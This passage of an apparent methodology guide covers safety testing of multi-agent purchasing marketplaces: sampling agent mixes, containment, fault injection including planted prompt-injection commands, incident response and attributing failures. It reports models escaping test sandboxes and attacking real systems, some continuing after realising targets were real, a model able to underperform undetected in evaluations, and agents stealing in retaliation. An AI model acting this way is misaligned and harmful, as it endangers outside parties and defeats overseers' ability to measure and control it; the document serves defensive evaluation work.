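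*Customised agents* cause a similar problem even when the model is not public. Hundreds of buyers may use the same purchasing agent with their own instructions, tools and spending limits. The evaluator could group these customised versions by the features most likely to change their behaviour, such as their objective and permissions, and draw a random sample from each group. Finding rare settings requires a fairly large sample. If 5% of buyers have given their agent a dangerous permission, a sample of 20 agents has a 36% chance of including none of those agents, and the evaluator would need to sample 59 to reduce that chance below 5%.

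The operator should draw the sample of deployers' configurations itself, and its terms should require deployers to cooperate. Asking for volunteers would be easier, but careful deployers would be more likely to respond. The operator should also add the most permissive configuration its rules allow, even if no deployer has chosen it yet.

*Old versions* matter because deployers do not all update at once. Counting one old version of each of the six kinds as a separate kind would raise the number of compositions from 6,188 to 1,352,078. The smaller plan would grow from 22 compositions to 79, or 1,580 runs. To save money, the evaluator could include only old versions that take part in a substantial share of negotiations and test each with the most common partners. If an old version fails, the operator can stop admitting it, which may be cheaper than testing it again with everyone else.

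### Developers who refuse to take part

A developer may refuse to take part because it does not want rivals to study its agent, or because it expects a bad result. If it expects a bad result, testing only the remaining agents will make the marketplace look safer than it is. An operator that makes participation a condition of entry should require developers to accept the whole test plan, because a developer that could veto particular partners could avoid the combinations most likely to fail.

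When the operator cannot compel a developer to cooperate, the evaluator may be able to use the agent as an ordinary customer, if the terms of service permit it. This tests the real product with its real harness. But the evaluator could not keep the version constant, so the developer could change the agent halfway through the test.

Failing that, the evaluator can build a stand-in from the same model or a similar one. A stand-in fills the empty place and can show how the participating agents react to that style of negotiation, but not whether the absent developer's agent is safe. The report should label it as a stand-in and not give the developer a pass or a fail.

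A developer's refusal to take part does not prove that its agent is dangerous, so the accurate result is "not tested". The operator can still act on that result, for example by excluding the agent or requiring human approval for its orders. If "not tested" had no consequences, a developer with a weak agent would do better to refuse than to take part and fail.

### What to report about omitted agents

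Omitting a small part of the market from testing can leave most of its interactions untested. Suppose the tested kinds make up 80% of the agents in the marketplace. If agents meet at random, both agents are of a tested kind in only 64% of two-agent negotiations. In groups of 12, all the agents are of tested kinds only about 7% of the time. A report that correctly claimed to cover 80% of agents could therefore mislead readers about how many interactions it covered.

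The missing agents also make the overall failure rate uncertain. If the tested kinds account for 80% of deals and overspend in 1% of them, the rate for all deals could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on how often the untested kinds overspend. Even this range assumes that the tested agents behave the same way when the others are present, which the evaluator has not been able to check.

A standard should therefore require the evaluator to publish:

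- every kind of agent known to operate in the marketplace, with its estimated share of interactions and the date and source of the estimate
- each kind left out and the reason, such as cost, lack of access or the developer's refusal
- the rule for choosing compositions, fixed before the first run, and any planned composition that the evaluator did not run
- the roles, minority shares and group sizes that the test did not cover
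- each stand-in, with its model and harness and any known differences from the agent it replaces
- which partners the developers knew in advance
- the share of two-agent interactions in which both sides were of a tested kind

Developers that withdraw after seeing their results should stay on the list, with the date of withdrawal. Their completed runs should also stay in the analysis, because otherwise a developer could improve the published result by withdrawing. If naming a deployer would reveal a trade secret, the evaluator could instead describe the deployer's agent by model, harness and role.

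The list should also limit what participants may claim. If an agent passed a test with five other kinds of agent in a 12-place market, its developer could say it was "tested with these five kinds, in these roles", followed by the date and the share of interactions covered. The developer could not shorten this to "safe with other agents".

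## Building the test environment and running it safely

After choosing which agents to combine, the evaluator has to build a marketplace where they can trade. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from testing a model to testing a system, and then to testing several agents, adds sources of variance at each step. The evaluator cannot remove all of them but can decide which settings to fix, which to vary and which to leave to the developers.

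A workable rule is to give every agent the same marketplace and leave each agent as its developer ships it. This suits a test of finished products. To compare the models themselves, the evaluator would have to run them all in the same harness.

### A common interface

Most benchmarks come with their own harness, so an evaluator can swap models but cannot easily test a finished agent. According to AgentBeats, a platform for testing agents, a company may have to adapt its agent ten times to run it on ten benchmarks, and the adapted versions may not behave like the product.

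AgentBeats requires only that agents follow two public protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A) carries tasks and messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) illustrates A2A with a hiring manager's agent that needs candidates. The hiring manager's agent reads the "agent card" that lists a recruiting agent's skills, sends the recruiting agent a task and receives the results. Neither agent needs information about the other's model or harness.

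The evaluation also runs as an agent, called the *judge agent*, which hands out tasks, collects results and calculates scores. In the server marketplace, it would use A2A to send each buying agent an order and a budget, and the buying agents would search the stock list through MCP. *AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a five-month competition attracted 298 judge agents and 467 agents to be tested. Many developers can evidently use the interface, but these numbers do not measure how their agents affect one another.

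The AgentBeats tutorial describes each test in a short file that names the judge agent, the participants and the settings. The platform runs the agents in containers, which are software packages that start in the same state each time. A safety test could reuse this setup but not the tutorial's sample leaderboard, which keeps only each agent's best score. An agent that fails half the time would have a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Participants also choose whether to submit a result after seeing it. A standard should require the evaluator to register every run in advance and keep every result.

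Agents that share an interface can still have unequal chances. AgentBeats participants can use their own accounts to pay for model access, so one may buy far more computation than another. Some agents may also need a converter to use A2A, and lose details in the conversion. If a supplier sells its last servers to whoever orders first, an agent that answers in two seconds will beat one that takes 40, even if the slower agent made a better offer. To prevent this, the evaluator can collect all the orders in a round before processing any, unless the real marketplace rewards speed.

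The protocols also leave out many of the marketplace's rules. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance. The evaluator may therefore have to define its own message to tell an agent that its spending limit has changed. The standard should publish the message's format so that an agent doesn't fail merely because its developer had never seen it.

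### Tools, memory and computing budget

Every buying agent should have the same marketplace tools, such as a stock search and an order form. A harness may add its own tools, for example a price forecaster. Removing them would change the product, so the evaluator should leave them in place and list them in the report. Agents should have the same permissions in the test that they will have in the real marketplace.

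The evaluator has to decide what agents may remember from one run to the next. If a buying agent learns a supplier's lowest price in one run and uses it in another, the order of the runs affects the results. Each run should therefore start from the same saved memory, which can be empty or contain a documented trading history. To study long-term memory, the evaluator can link several runs and treat the series as a single run.

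Computing budgets are difficult to equalise. With a budget of $1, an agent gets 500,000 tokens from a model that costs $2 per million, but only 100,000 from one that costs $10 per million. If both agents got the same number of tokens, one could spend five times as much as the other. In a product test, evaluators can use each developer's standard settings up to a spending cap and report what each agent used. Repeating a few runs with twice the cap would show whether the budget affects the result. If an agent reaches the cap during a negotiation, evaluators should report that too, because the failure may not reflect how the agent negotiates.

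### Channels, length and human approval

The evaluator has to specify who can send messages to whom and who can read them. Public price listings also count as a channel, since Anthropic's agents matched prices through them without exchanging messages. If the real marketplace cannot prevent suppliers' agents from communicating privately, the evaluator should run the test both with and without a private channel.

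The evaluator can keep agents from knowing when a run will end by deciding at random after each round whether to continue. With an 80% chance of continuing, a run lasts five rounds on average, but one run in five stops after the first round and only about one in ten lasts more than ten. If a test needs time for a spending limit to change, the evaluator can set a minimum length and start the random stopping after that.

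Some agents need a person's approval for certain actions. Reid and colleagues describe checkpoints in the harness that control how much an agent can do on its own. If real managers approved orders during the test, the results would depend partly on how carefully each manager read them, and few managers could sit through hundreds of runs. The evaluator can instead use a script that approves every order within the limit after a fixed delay. But a script that never makes a mistake could make the agents look safer than they would be with a tired manager. Repeating the test with a script that approves every order would show how much of the safety depends on the approver.

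### Injected faults

In a *fault injection* test, the evaluator deliberately causes a problem to see how the agents respond. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 10 servers and the supplier's agent accepts, but the evaluator withholds the confirmation. The buyer's agent waits and then orders again. If the supplier's agent treats this as a new order, the buyer gets 20 servers. A test script that always confirmed orders would not reveal this duplicate order.

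| Fault | What the evaluator does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | Lowers the spending limit during a negotiation | Orders above the new limit |
| Lost confirmation | Withholds the reply to an order | A second order for the same servers |
| Outdated data | Lists stock that another buyer has already bought | Promises the supplier cannot keep |
| False message | Has one agent announce a shortage that does not exist | Agents that repeat the claim or act on it |
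| Hidden instruction | Places a command in a product description | Agents that obey the command |
| Failed tool | Switches off the payment service for two rounds | Repeated requests that overload the service |

The evaluator should introduce one fault at a time, at a randomly chosen moment, and compare the results with runs that have the same settings but no fault. The six faults also form 15 pairs. Testing every pair would take many runs, so the evaluator should start with faults that are likely to occur together. For example, an overloaded payment service may also lose confirmations.

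### Marketplace rules can change the ranking

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much an environment's rules matter by keeping the models and games fixed and changing only the mechanism for supporting cooperation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, tested both with and without reasoning.

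The researchers used four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which selfish play can leave everyone worse off than cooperation. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. Under most mechanisms, they ran every combination of models three times, and the study produced more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common over time.

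| Mechanism | What the players can do | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Play once | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | Meet the same partner for several rounds | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Simple reputation | Meet new partners and see their recent behaviour | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Extended reputation | Also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved | 0.227 | Not calculated |
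| Mediation | Let a third party with a published plan decide for them | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players could sustain cooperation under all four kinds of mechanism, so the differences come from how the models used them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract makes the incentives explicit, while a reputation system leaves agents to interpret a partner's history. Extra history may have made that interpretation harder.

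The ranking of the models also depended on the mechanism. Under extended reputation, Qwen3-30B had the highest score (0.315) and Gemini without reasoning the lowest (0.089). Under mediation, Gemini scored 0.853 and Qwen3-30B 0.583. A marketplace that relied on customer ratings could therefore choose the wrong agent if it used results from a test with a mediator.

Even small settings can affect the results. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied how many past rounds agents could see and how likely another round was. Reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should give agents less reason to cooperate. Neither setting made much difference when the same partners met repeatedly.

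These results do not show that a marketplace should introduce contracts. The games were simple, and the researchers tried only one or two versions of each mechanism. Tewolde regards the ranking as a starting point that could change if other versions were tested. Contracts that help a buyer and a supplier cooperate might also help suppliers fix prices, and he argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

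A standard should require evaluators to keep a marketplace's existing rules constant across tests. If the operator is still considering a rule, such as a rating system, evaluators should test the same agents with and without it. Tewolde proposes a "mechanism card" that would describe a mechanism's requirements, the version tested, its performance and any safety failures. The standard should also require a record of each run because, as *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out, a developer's model card describes the trained model but not how anyone queried it.

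### Realism and containment

A realistic environment gives agents more ways to affect the outside world. A buying agent may need product pages, email and a payment service. A test order could reach a real supplier if these are live, but if they are simulated, the evaluator may miss problems that arise only on the open internet. *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models, considers internet access necessary to fully test the models' cybersecurity skills.

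In 2026, several developers disclosed that models had reached outside systems during such tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said this had happened in environments run by Irregular, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available. In one case, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Willison (2026), the model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

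OpenAI had a different kind of failure in its own test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that the company's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face. An evaluator can check for an open internet connection by trying to reach outside addresses before each run. This check would miss an unknown flaw, so the evaluator also needs more barriers and monitoring that still works if the first barrier fails.

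According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. In a joint test, one configuration error can expose every participant's agents at once. SC Media argues that customers should have a contractual right to learn whether their past runs used a configuration that later proves faulty. Evaluators can only tell them if they keep a record of each run's configuration.

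A marketplace test doesn't need live internet access, because its agents are trading, not looking for security flaws. The evaluator can provide saved product pages, simulated email and a payment service that moves no money. Invented companies should use domain names reserved for testing, so that none matches a real company's domain. The saved pages will go out of date, so the evaluator should replace them between rounds of testing.

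Agents that run on their developers' servers are harder to contain, because the evaluator can block their messages to the marketplace but not their harness's access to the internet. Running the harness in the evaluator's environment is safer if the only connection allowed is to the model, through a monitored gateway. The developer would also have to switch off any web search that runs on its servers, because that traffic would not pass through the gateway. If a developer refuses, the evaluator should treat the agent as uncontained and exclude it from tests with risky tools or instructions.

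### Who stops the run, watches the agents and informs outsiders

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The document uses "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires of federal agencies. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These actions can include unauthorised payments as well as cyberattacks.

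The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A joint test has to divide the work among several parties.

**Stopping a run.** According to the National Law Review's summary, the practices call for automatically shutting down affected agents and pausing similar ones. In a joint test, similar agents would include those in other runs that use the same model or harness. The evaluator's software should stop the run if an agent crosses a boundary or monitoring fails. Each developer should also be able to stop its own agent, and the marketplace operator should be able to request a pause.

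A developer could misuse the power to stop a run by ending one that was going badly. The evaluator should keep every stopped run in the results, with the time, the reason and the name of whoever stopped it. No participant should be able to restart a run alone. The practices call for checking that monitoring, network limits and shutdown tools work before a run restarts. They also suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.

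The practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the computer it runs on and the network. The evaluator can watch the computer, the network and all messages. A model's reasoning is more sensitive, because it may reveal how the developer built its product.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes this concern in talks about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In a joint test, that rule would prevent anyone with access to one participant's internal information from working with the others. It would be more practical for each developer to monitor its own model's reasoning and report alerts immediately, while the evaluator monitors every agent's actions.

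Developers have a reason to overlook their own agents' failures, so they should also preserve the reasoning records for later inspection. The practices recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that investigators cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the original model. A rival developer's model could do the cross-checking, but it should run on the evaluator's systems so that the rival does not see the records.

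**Informing affected parties.** The practices call for notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. The evaluator should send these notices, because it has the combined record and can act without waiting for developers to agree on who was responsible. The participation agreement should set a deadline and require developers to supply the relevant transcripts. The evaluator should also publish contact details so outsiders can report problems.

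Victims may not notice an incident. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026 and notified three affected organisations four days later, according to News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026). The cases dated back to April, and two of the organisations had not known about them. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company.

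The definition of a control incident needs an addition for joint tests. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action as "instructed" if an adversary caused it, for example by hiding a command in a web page. Suppose the evaluator plants such a command in a product description and a buying agent responds by emailing a real company. The email may not count as a control incident, although it affects the company in the same way an uninstructed email would. The standard should require the evaluator to stop the run and inform the company, regardless of what caused the action.

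### Agents that recognise the test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. News Anyway reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection in adversarial settings. This does not establish that the model does so in ordinary tests, but it means that a good safety result could partly reflect the agent's recognition of the test.

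Agents can also mistake the real world for a test. In three of Anthropic's cases, models initially took outside systems for part of the exercise, according to *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, on the blog thezvi. One stopped when it realised the target was real, and two continued. An agent that believes nothing is at stake may take more risks than it would in deployment, so an agent's recognising a test can make the result too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

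In a joint test, one agent could tell the others that they are in a simulation. The evaluator should search the agents' messages and any available reasoning for such remarks, and record when they first appear. It can also make the environment more realistic, for instance with varied company names and prices instead of "Supplier 1" and round numbers. If agents overspend more often in the more realistic version, the report should give both rates.

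When some agents show that they have recognised the test, the evaluator can estimate how much recognition might have lowered the failure rate. Suppose buying agents overspend in 1.5% of negotiations and show signs of recognition in 40%. If recognition prevented all overspending, the failures came from the other 60%, where the rate was 1.5% / 0.6 = 2.5%. The population would pass a 2% limit on the observed rate but fail it on the adjusted rate. This calculation assumes that the two groups of negotiations were otherwise alike, and it cannot correct for agents that recognise the test without showing it.

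Even if agents recognize that they are being tested, a failure shows that they can fail under the tested conditions, though its frequency in deployment is uncertain. Comparisons between versions of the test may also remain informative. If suppliers charge more when they have a private channel, test recognition explains the difference only if it also differed between the two versions or changed how agents used the channel. The least reliable conclusion is that a failure will not happen in deployment because it never happened in the test. The marketplace can check this by giving agents low spending limits at first and comparing their early real negotiations with those in the test.

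### A run sheet for the server marketplace

The run sheet below covers one of 20 runs with two kinds of agent, A and B. The spending limit falls during ten of the runs and stays the same in the other ten. The evaluator fills in the sheet before the run but shows it to developers only after the series ends, because it reveals when the fault will occur.

| Item | Setting for run 7 of 20 |
|---|---|
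| Composition | Six A agents as buyers and six B agents as suppliers |
| Task | Each buyer needs ten servers and may spend up to $20,000; each supplier maximises its profit |
| Versions | Exact model, harness and instructions for A and B; the evaluator checks them against the submitted versions |
| Interface | A2A for messages and MCP for tools; all orders in a round arrive before the evaluator processes any |
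| Permissions | Buyers can search, negotiate and order; suppliers can see and change only their own offers |
| Memory | Empty at the start; agents keep their own notes until the run ends |
| Computing budget | Developers' standard settings, with a cap of $0.80 per agent |
| Channels | Public listings and private messages between buyer and supplier; no private messages between suppliers |
| Marketplace rules | Same trading partners throughout; no ratings, mediator or side payments |
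| Length | At least ten rounds, then an 80% chance of another after each round; agents do not know this rule |
| Human approval | A script answers after one round and approves every order within the current limit |
| Injected fault | The limit falls to $10,000 after round 6; the evaluator logs when each buyer's agent receives the message |
| Main outcome | Orders above the limit in force, with the numbers of negotiations and completed deals |
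| Containment | Saved web pages, simulated email and payments; connections only to the two models, through a monitored gateway |
| Check before starting | Staff try to reach an outside address, trigger the shutdown and confirm that the logs record both attempts |
| Monitoring | The evaluator watches all actions and messages; each developer watches its own model's reasoning and reports alerts immediately |
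| Automatic stop | An agent reaches an outside system or uses a decoy password, or monitoring fails |
| Manual stop | The evaluator can stop the run and each developer its own agent; the result stays on record |
| Restart | A named senior manager at the evaluator approves it after staff repeat the checks |
| Notification | The evaluator informs affected outsiders within 24 hours of discovery and all participants on the same day |
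| Signs of test recognition | The evaluator records the first remark about a test and which agents received it |
| Records to keep | This sheet, software versions, random choices, messages, tool calls, blocked actions, costs and the reason the run ended |

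## Analysing the results and assigning responsibility

Suppose the evaluator runs the server marketplace 20 times with 12 agents each time. The results file has 240 rows, one per agent in each run, but rows from the same run are not independent, because the agents compete for the same stock and react to each other's messages. If a supplier's agent announces a shortage that does not exist and six buyers overspend as a result, the file contains six failures with the same cause.

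### Counting runs instead of agents

A standard formula for grouped data estimates how much information the rows contain:

effective sample size = number of rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of agents in a run and ρ is the correlation between the results of two agents in the same run. With 12 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 6.5, so the 240 rows carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. If agents overspent in 10% of the rows, treating all 240 as independent would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 10.

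Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size. With 24 agents per run, it would rise only from 37 to 38, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 74.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the term *pseudoreplication* for the mistake of counting related observations as independent. In its example, a network simulation records a million data packets in one run, but the run is still a single observation of that network. The guide recommends summarising each run by one number, such as the share of buyers that overspent, and basing all further calculations on those numbers, so that the evaluator does not need to know how strongly the observations within a run are correlated.

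*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested how interaction changes agents that start out almost identical. Eight copies of the model Qwen3-122B-FP8 received private briefings and spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, they answered a short personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that received the same briefings but had no discussion.

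Zheng and colleagues rightly conclude that each group counts as one observation. The better reason they give is that agents in a discussion affect each other's results. The shift is weak evidence for the conclusion, because copies that spent the same number of steps writing alone showed about three quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Agents that each change on their own would still be independent of one another.

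Their analysis shows how much an evaluator can learn from a few runs. In one scenario, they compared eight runs with discussion and five without, and every run with discussion had a higher average than any run without it. Of the 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of these sizes, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. With three runs of each version, the same test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference. A standard that uses this test with the usual 5% threshold should therefore require at least four runs of each version.

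A single run doesn't show how much results vary between runs. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) had only one simulation per condition for most of its tests and estimated uncertainty by resampling the agents, which captures only variation between agents. Where it had repeated simulations, it resampled whole runs first and then the agents within them. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of agents that have to survive, used five runs per setting and cautions against relying on small differences. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran its simulated online forum 30 times.

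Runs can also be related to one another. If the 20 runs repeat five purchasing scenarios four times each, they provide little evidence about other purchases. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis accounts for repeated attempts at the same item. Evaluators who want to generalise to new purchases should use many scenarios and group the runs by scenario in the analysis.

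### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose the payment service did not collapse in any of the 20 runs. If the true probability of a collapse is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, so the highest remaining rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
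| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After 20 runs without a collapse, the service could still collapse in about one run in seven. The textbook error bar would not show this, because its width is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The full plan of 22 compositions takes 440 runs. If no run collapsed, the upper limit on the average collapse rate across the plan would be 0.7%, but the limit for each composition would be 13.9%. The evaluator could therefore not show that any particular mix of agents had a collapse rate below 1%.

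To get a stricter limit by counting negotiations instead of runs, the evaluator needs to know how strongly overspending is correlated among buyers in the same run. With six buyers in each run, 20 runs without overspending contain 120 negotiations, and if these were independent, the upper limit would be 2.5%. But the evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from runs in which nobody overspends. Unless earlier tests provide an estimate, the 150 independent negotiations needed for a 2% limit should come from 150 separate runs.

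Testing many combinations can also produce false alarms. Measuring seven harms in 22 compositions gives 154 comparisons. Even if no composition had a problem, about eight comparisons would cross a 5% significance threshold by chance. The evaluator should name the most important comparisons before the test and repeat any surprising result with new runs.

### Replacing one developer's agents

Suppose the payment service collapses in 12 of 20 runs with four agents each from developers A, B and C. To test whether A's agents contribute, the evaluator can replace them with four reference agents in the same roles and keep the other eight agents, the tasks and the marketplace rules unchanged. If the service no longer collapses in 20 new runs, A's agents were necessary for most of the collapses. If it still collapses in about 12, they probably were not.

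Smaller differences need more runs. If the collapse rate fell from 60% to 40%, the evaluator would need nearly 100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 runs of each, a drop of that size could easily be random variation.

Replacing one developer's agents at a time with reference agents can also miss a cause. Suppose A's agents send enough requests to overload the service on their own, and so do B's. Replacing only one developer's agents leaves the service overloaded by the other's, so both developers would appear uninvolved. To detect this, the evaluator has to test every combination of real and reference agents. At 20 runs per combination, three developers require 160 runs (eight combinations) and six require 1,280 (64 combinations).

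The evaluator can also replace part of an agent. If B's agents contribute to the collapse, running B's harness with a different model would show whether the problem depends on the model. This matters when different companies supply the harness and the model, since only one of them may be able to fix the problem.

Methods that need less computation can help the evaluator decide what to replace first. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several that use trained judges or prompted language models to pick out the faulty agent from the records of a failed run. The result is a hypothesis that the evaluator can test with a replacement experiment.

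*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined single runs in more detail, using simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network. The researchers took a run that ended in an extreme event, such as a market crash, replaced some actions with ones that experts considered safe, and simulated the consequences. The risk often built up long before the event in the economy, but arose almost immediately before it in the other two simulations.

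This method can show an investigator where to look in a long log, but it keeps the remaining actions fixed even when the events that led to them have changed. Suppose B's agent floods the payment service because A's agent has blocked its first request. If the investigator removes the block but replays the flood, B's agent seems to have caused the collapse on its own. In a replacement experiment, B's agent can react to the new situation.

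### Dividing a collapse among three developers

A replacement experiment may show that two developers' agents were both necessary for a collapse. Suppose the probability of collapse is 0.6 when agents from developers A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. Replacing either developer's agents lowers the probability by 0.6, so the two effects sum to 1.2, twice the probability to be explained.

The *Shapley value*, introduced in game theory in 1953, divides the total without counting anything twice. The calculation starts with reference agents in every place and brings back each developer's real agents in turn. Each developer is credited with the resulting change in the collapse probability, averaged over all possible orders. For developer i, the formula is

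φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of developers, S is a group of developers that does not include i, and v(S) is the collapse probability when only the developers in S have their real agents in the test. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. With three developers, there are six orders.

| Order in which the real agents return | Developer whose agents raise the probability from 0 to 0.6 |
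|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | B |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | B |
| C, B, A | A |

A's agents raise the probability by 0.6 in three of the six orders, so A receives 0.3. B also receives 0.3, and C receives 0.

The shares alone do not show how to prevent the collapse. They would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0 whether the collapse required both A's and B's agents or either developer's agents were enough to cause it. Fixing either A's or B's agents would prevent the collapse in the first case, but both developers would have to act in the second. The evaluator should therefore publish the collapse rate for all eight combinations as well as the shares.

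The shares are also uncertain. With 20 runs per combination, A's share of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.08. C's agents have no effect, but C's share could easily come out at 0.05 by chance, so the evaluator should not treat every positive share as evidence of involvement.

### How the reference agent changes the shares

In this calculation, the reference agents were harmless. If they instead sent as many requests as B's agents, replacing B's agents would make no difference, and the service would collapse with probability 0.6 whenever A's agents were present. A's share would rise to 0.6 and B's would fall to 0, although neither developer had changed anything. If the reference agents behaved like A's, B would be assigned the whole 0.6.

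If the service sometimes collapses with reference agents alone, the Shapley value divides only the risk that the developers' agents add. If the collapse rate is 0.1 with reference agents and 0.6 with the developers' agents, the developers' shares add up to 0.5.

A standard should require the evaluator to choose the reference agent before the test and explain the choice. A cautious reference agent shows how much risk the real agents add to a well-run market, and a typical one shows how much they add to the current market. If the two give very different shares of responsibility, the report should include both results.

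### Causal contribution and blame

Shapley values divide an outcome among developers according to their causal contributions, but two developers with equal shares may not be equally to blame. Suppose a marketplace's service collapses only when both A's and B's agents are present. Each developer receives a share of 0.3, even though A's agents keep to the marketplace's published request limit and B's agents ignore it.

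The same problem arises with retaliation. In Emergence World, the Claude agent Kade stole from Flora after Flora burned down Kade's home. Replacing Flora with a peaceful agent would probably have prevented the thefts, so an analysis of causal contribution would attribute them partly to Flora, even though Kade carried them out.

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator includes in the calculation. If the marketplace operator could have prevented the collapse with a technical limit on requests, its decision not to have one was also necessary for the collapse. When the operator is included, A, B and the operator each receive 0.2. Leaving the operator out would increase the developers' shares without any change in what happened, so an evaluator that works for the operator has a reason to do so.

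To assign responsibility, someone has to judge which rules each party broke, what it could have foreseen, what the law required of it and how easily it could have prevented the harm. A deployer may be more responsible than the developer if it told an otherwise careful agent to keep sending requests until an order went through. The evaluator can supply evidence for this judgement, such as the instructions, the message records and the replacement results. It should not present the Shapley shares as percentages of blame or use them to divide the cost of compensation.

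### Why one ranking can mislead

After measuring the harms, the evaluator may want to rank the agents by performance. Giving each agent a single score implies that it will probably beat any agent with a lower score. Murphy's model for *Agent Island*, for example, makes each player's chance of winning proportional to its skill. The skill scores of 5.64 for GPT-5.5 and 3.10 for GPT-5.2 imply that GPT-5.5 would win about 64% of games between the two. Such scores cannot describe agents that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

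Cycles occur in real systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined results among two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. One version used a value network, which judges positions, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves.

| Match | Share of games the first program won | Share predicted by Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% |
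| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% |

The Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Which program does best overall depends on the mix of opponents. The value-network version would win 67% of its games if nine in ten opponents were the policy-network version, but only 43% if nine in ten were Zen. In the marketplace, a buyer's agent could likewise bargain well with one developer's suppliers and badly with another's.

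Adding a copy of an agent to a test can change other agents' average scores even when no agent improves. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A almost always beats B, B almost always beats C, and C almost always beats A. If each wins 99% of the matches it is favoured to win, all three average 50%. If the test includes a second copy of C, B has two easy opponents and its average rises to 66%, while A's falls to 34%. A company that owned both B and C could therefore improve B's rank by entering C twice under different names.

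### Two ratings that copies cannot change

*Nash averaging*, proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, scores each agent against a calculated mix of opponents instead of weighting all opponents equally. The evaluator first converts each pair's results into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the first agent's chance of winning. An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 99% chance of winning has log-odds of 4.6. The evaluator then finds a Nash equilibrium, which is a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several, the evaluator uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's score is its average log-odds against this mix.

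In the cycle of A, B and C, the mix gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three score 0. When the evaluator adds the copy of C, C and its copy split C's weight, getting one sixth each, and every agent still scores 0. If one agent beats all the others, it gets the full weight, and the method scores the rest by how well they do against it.

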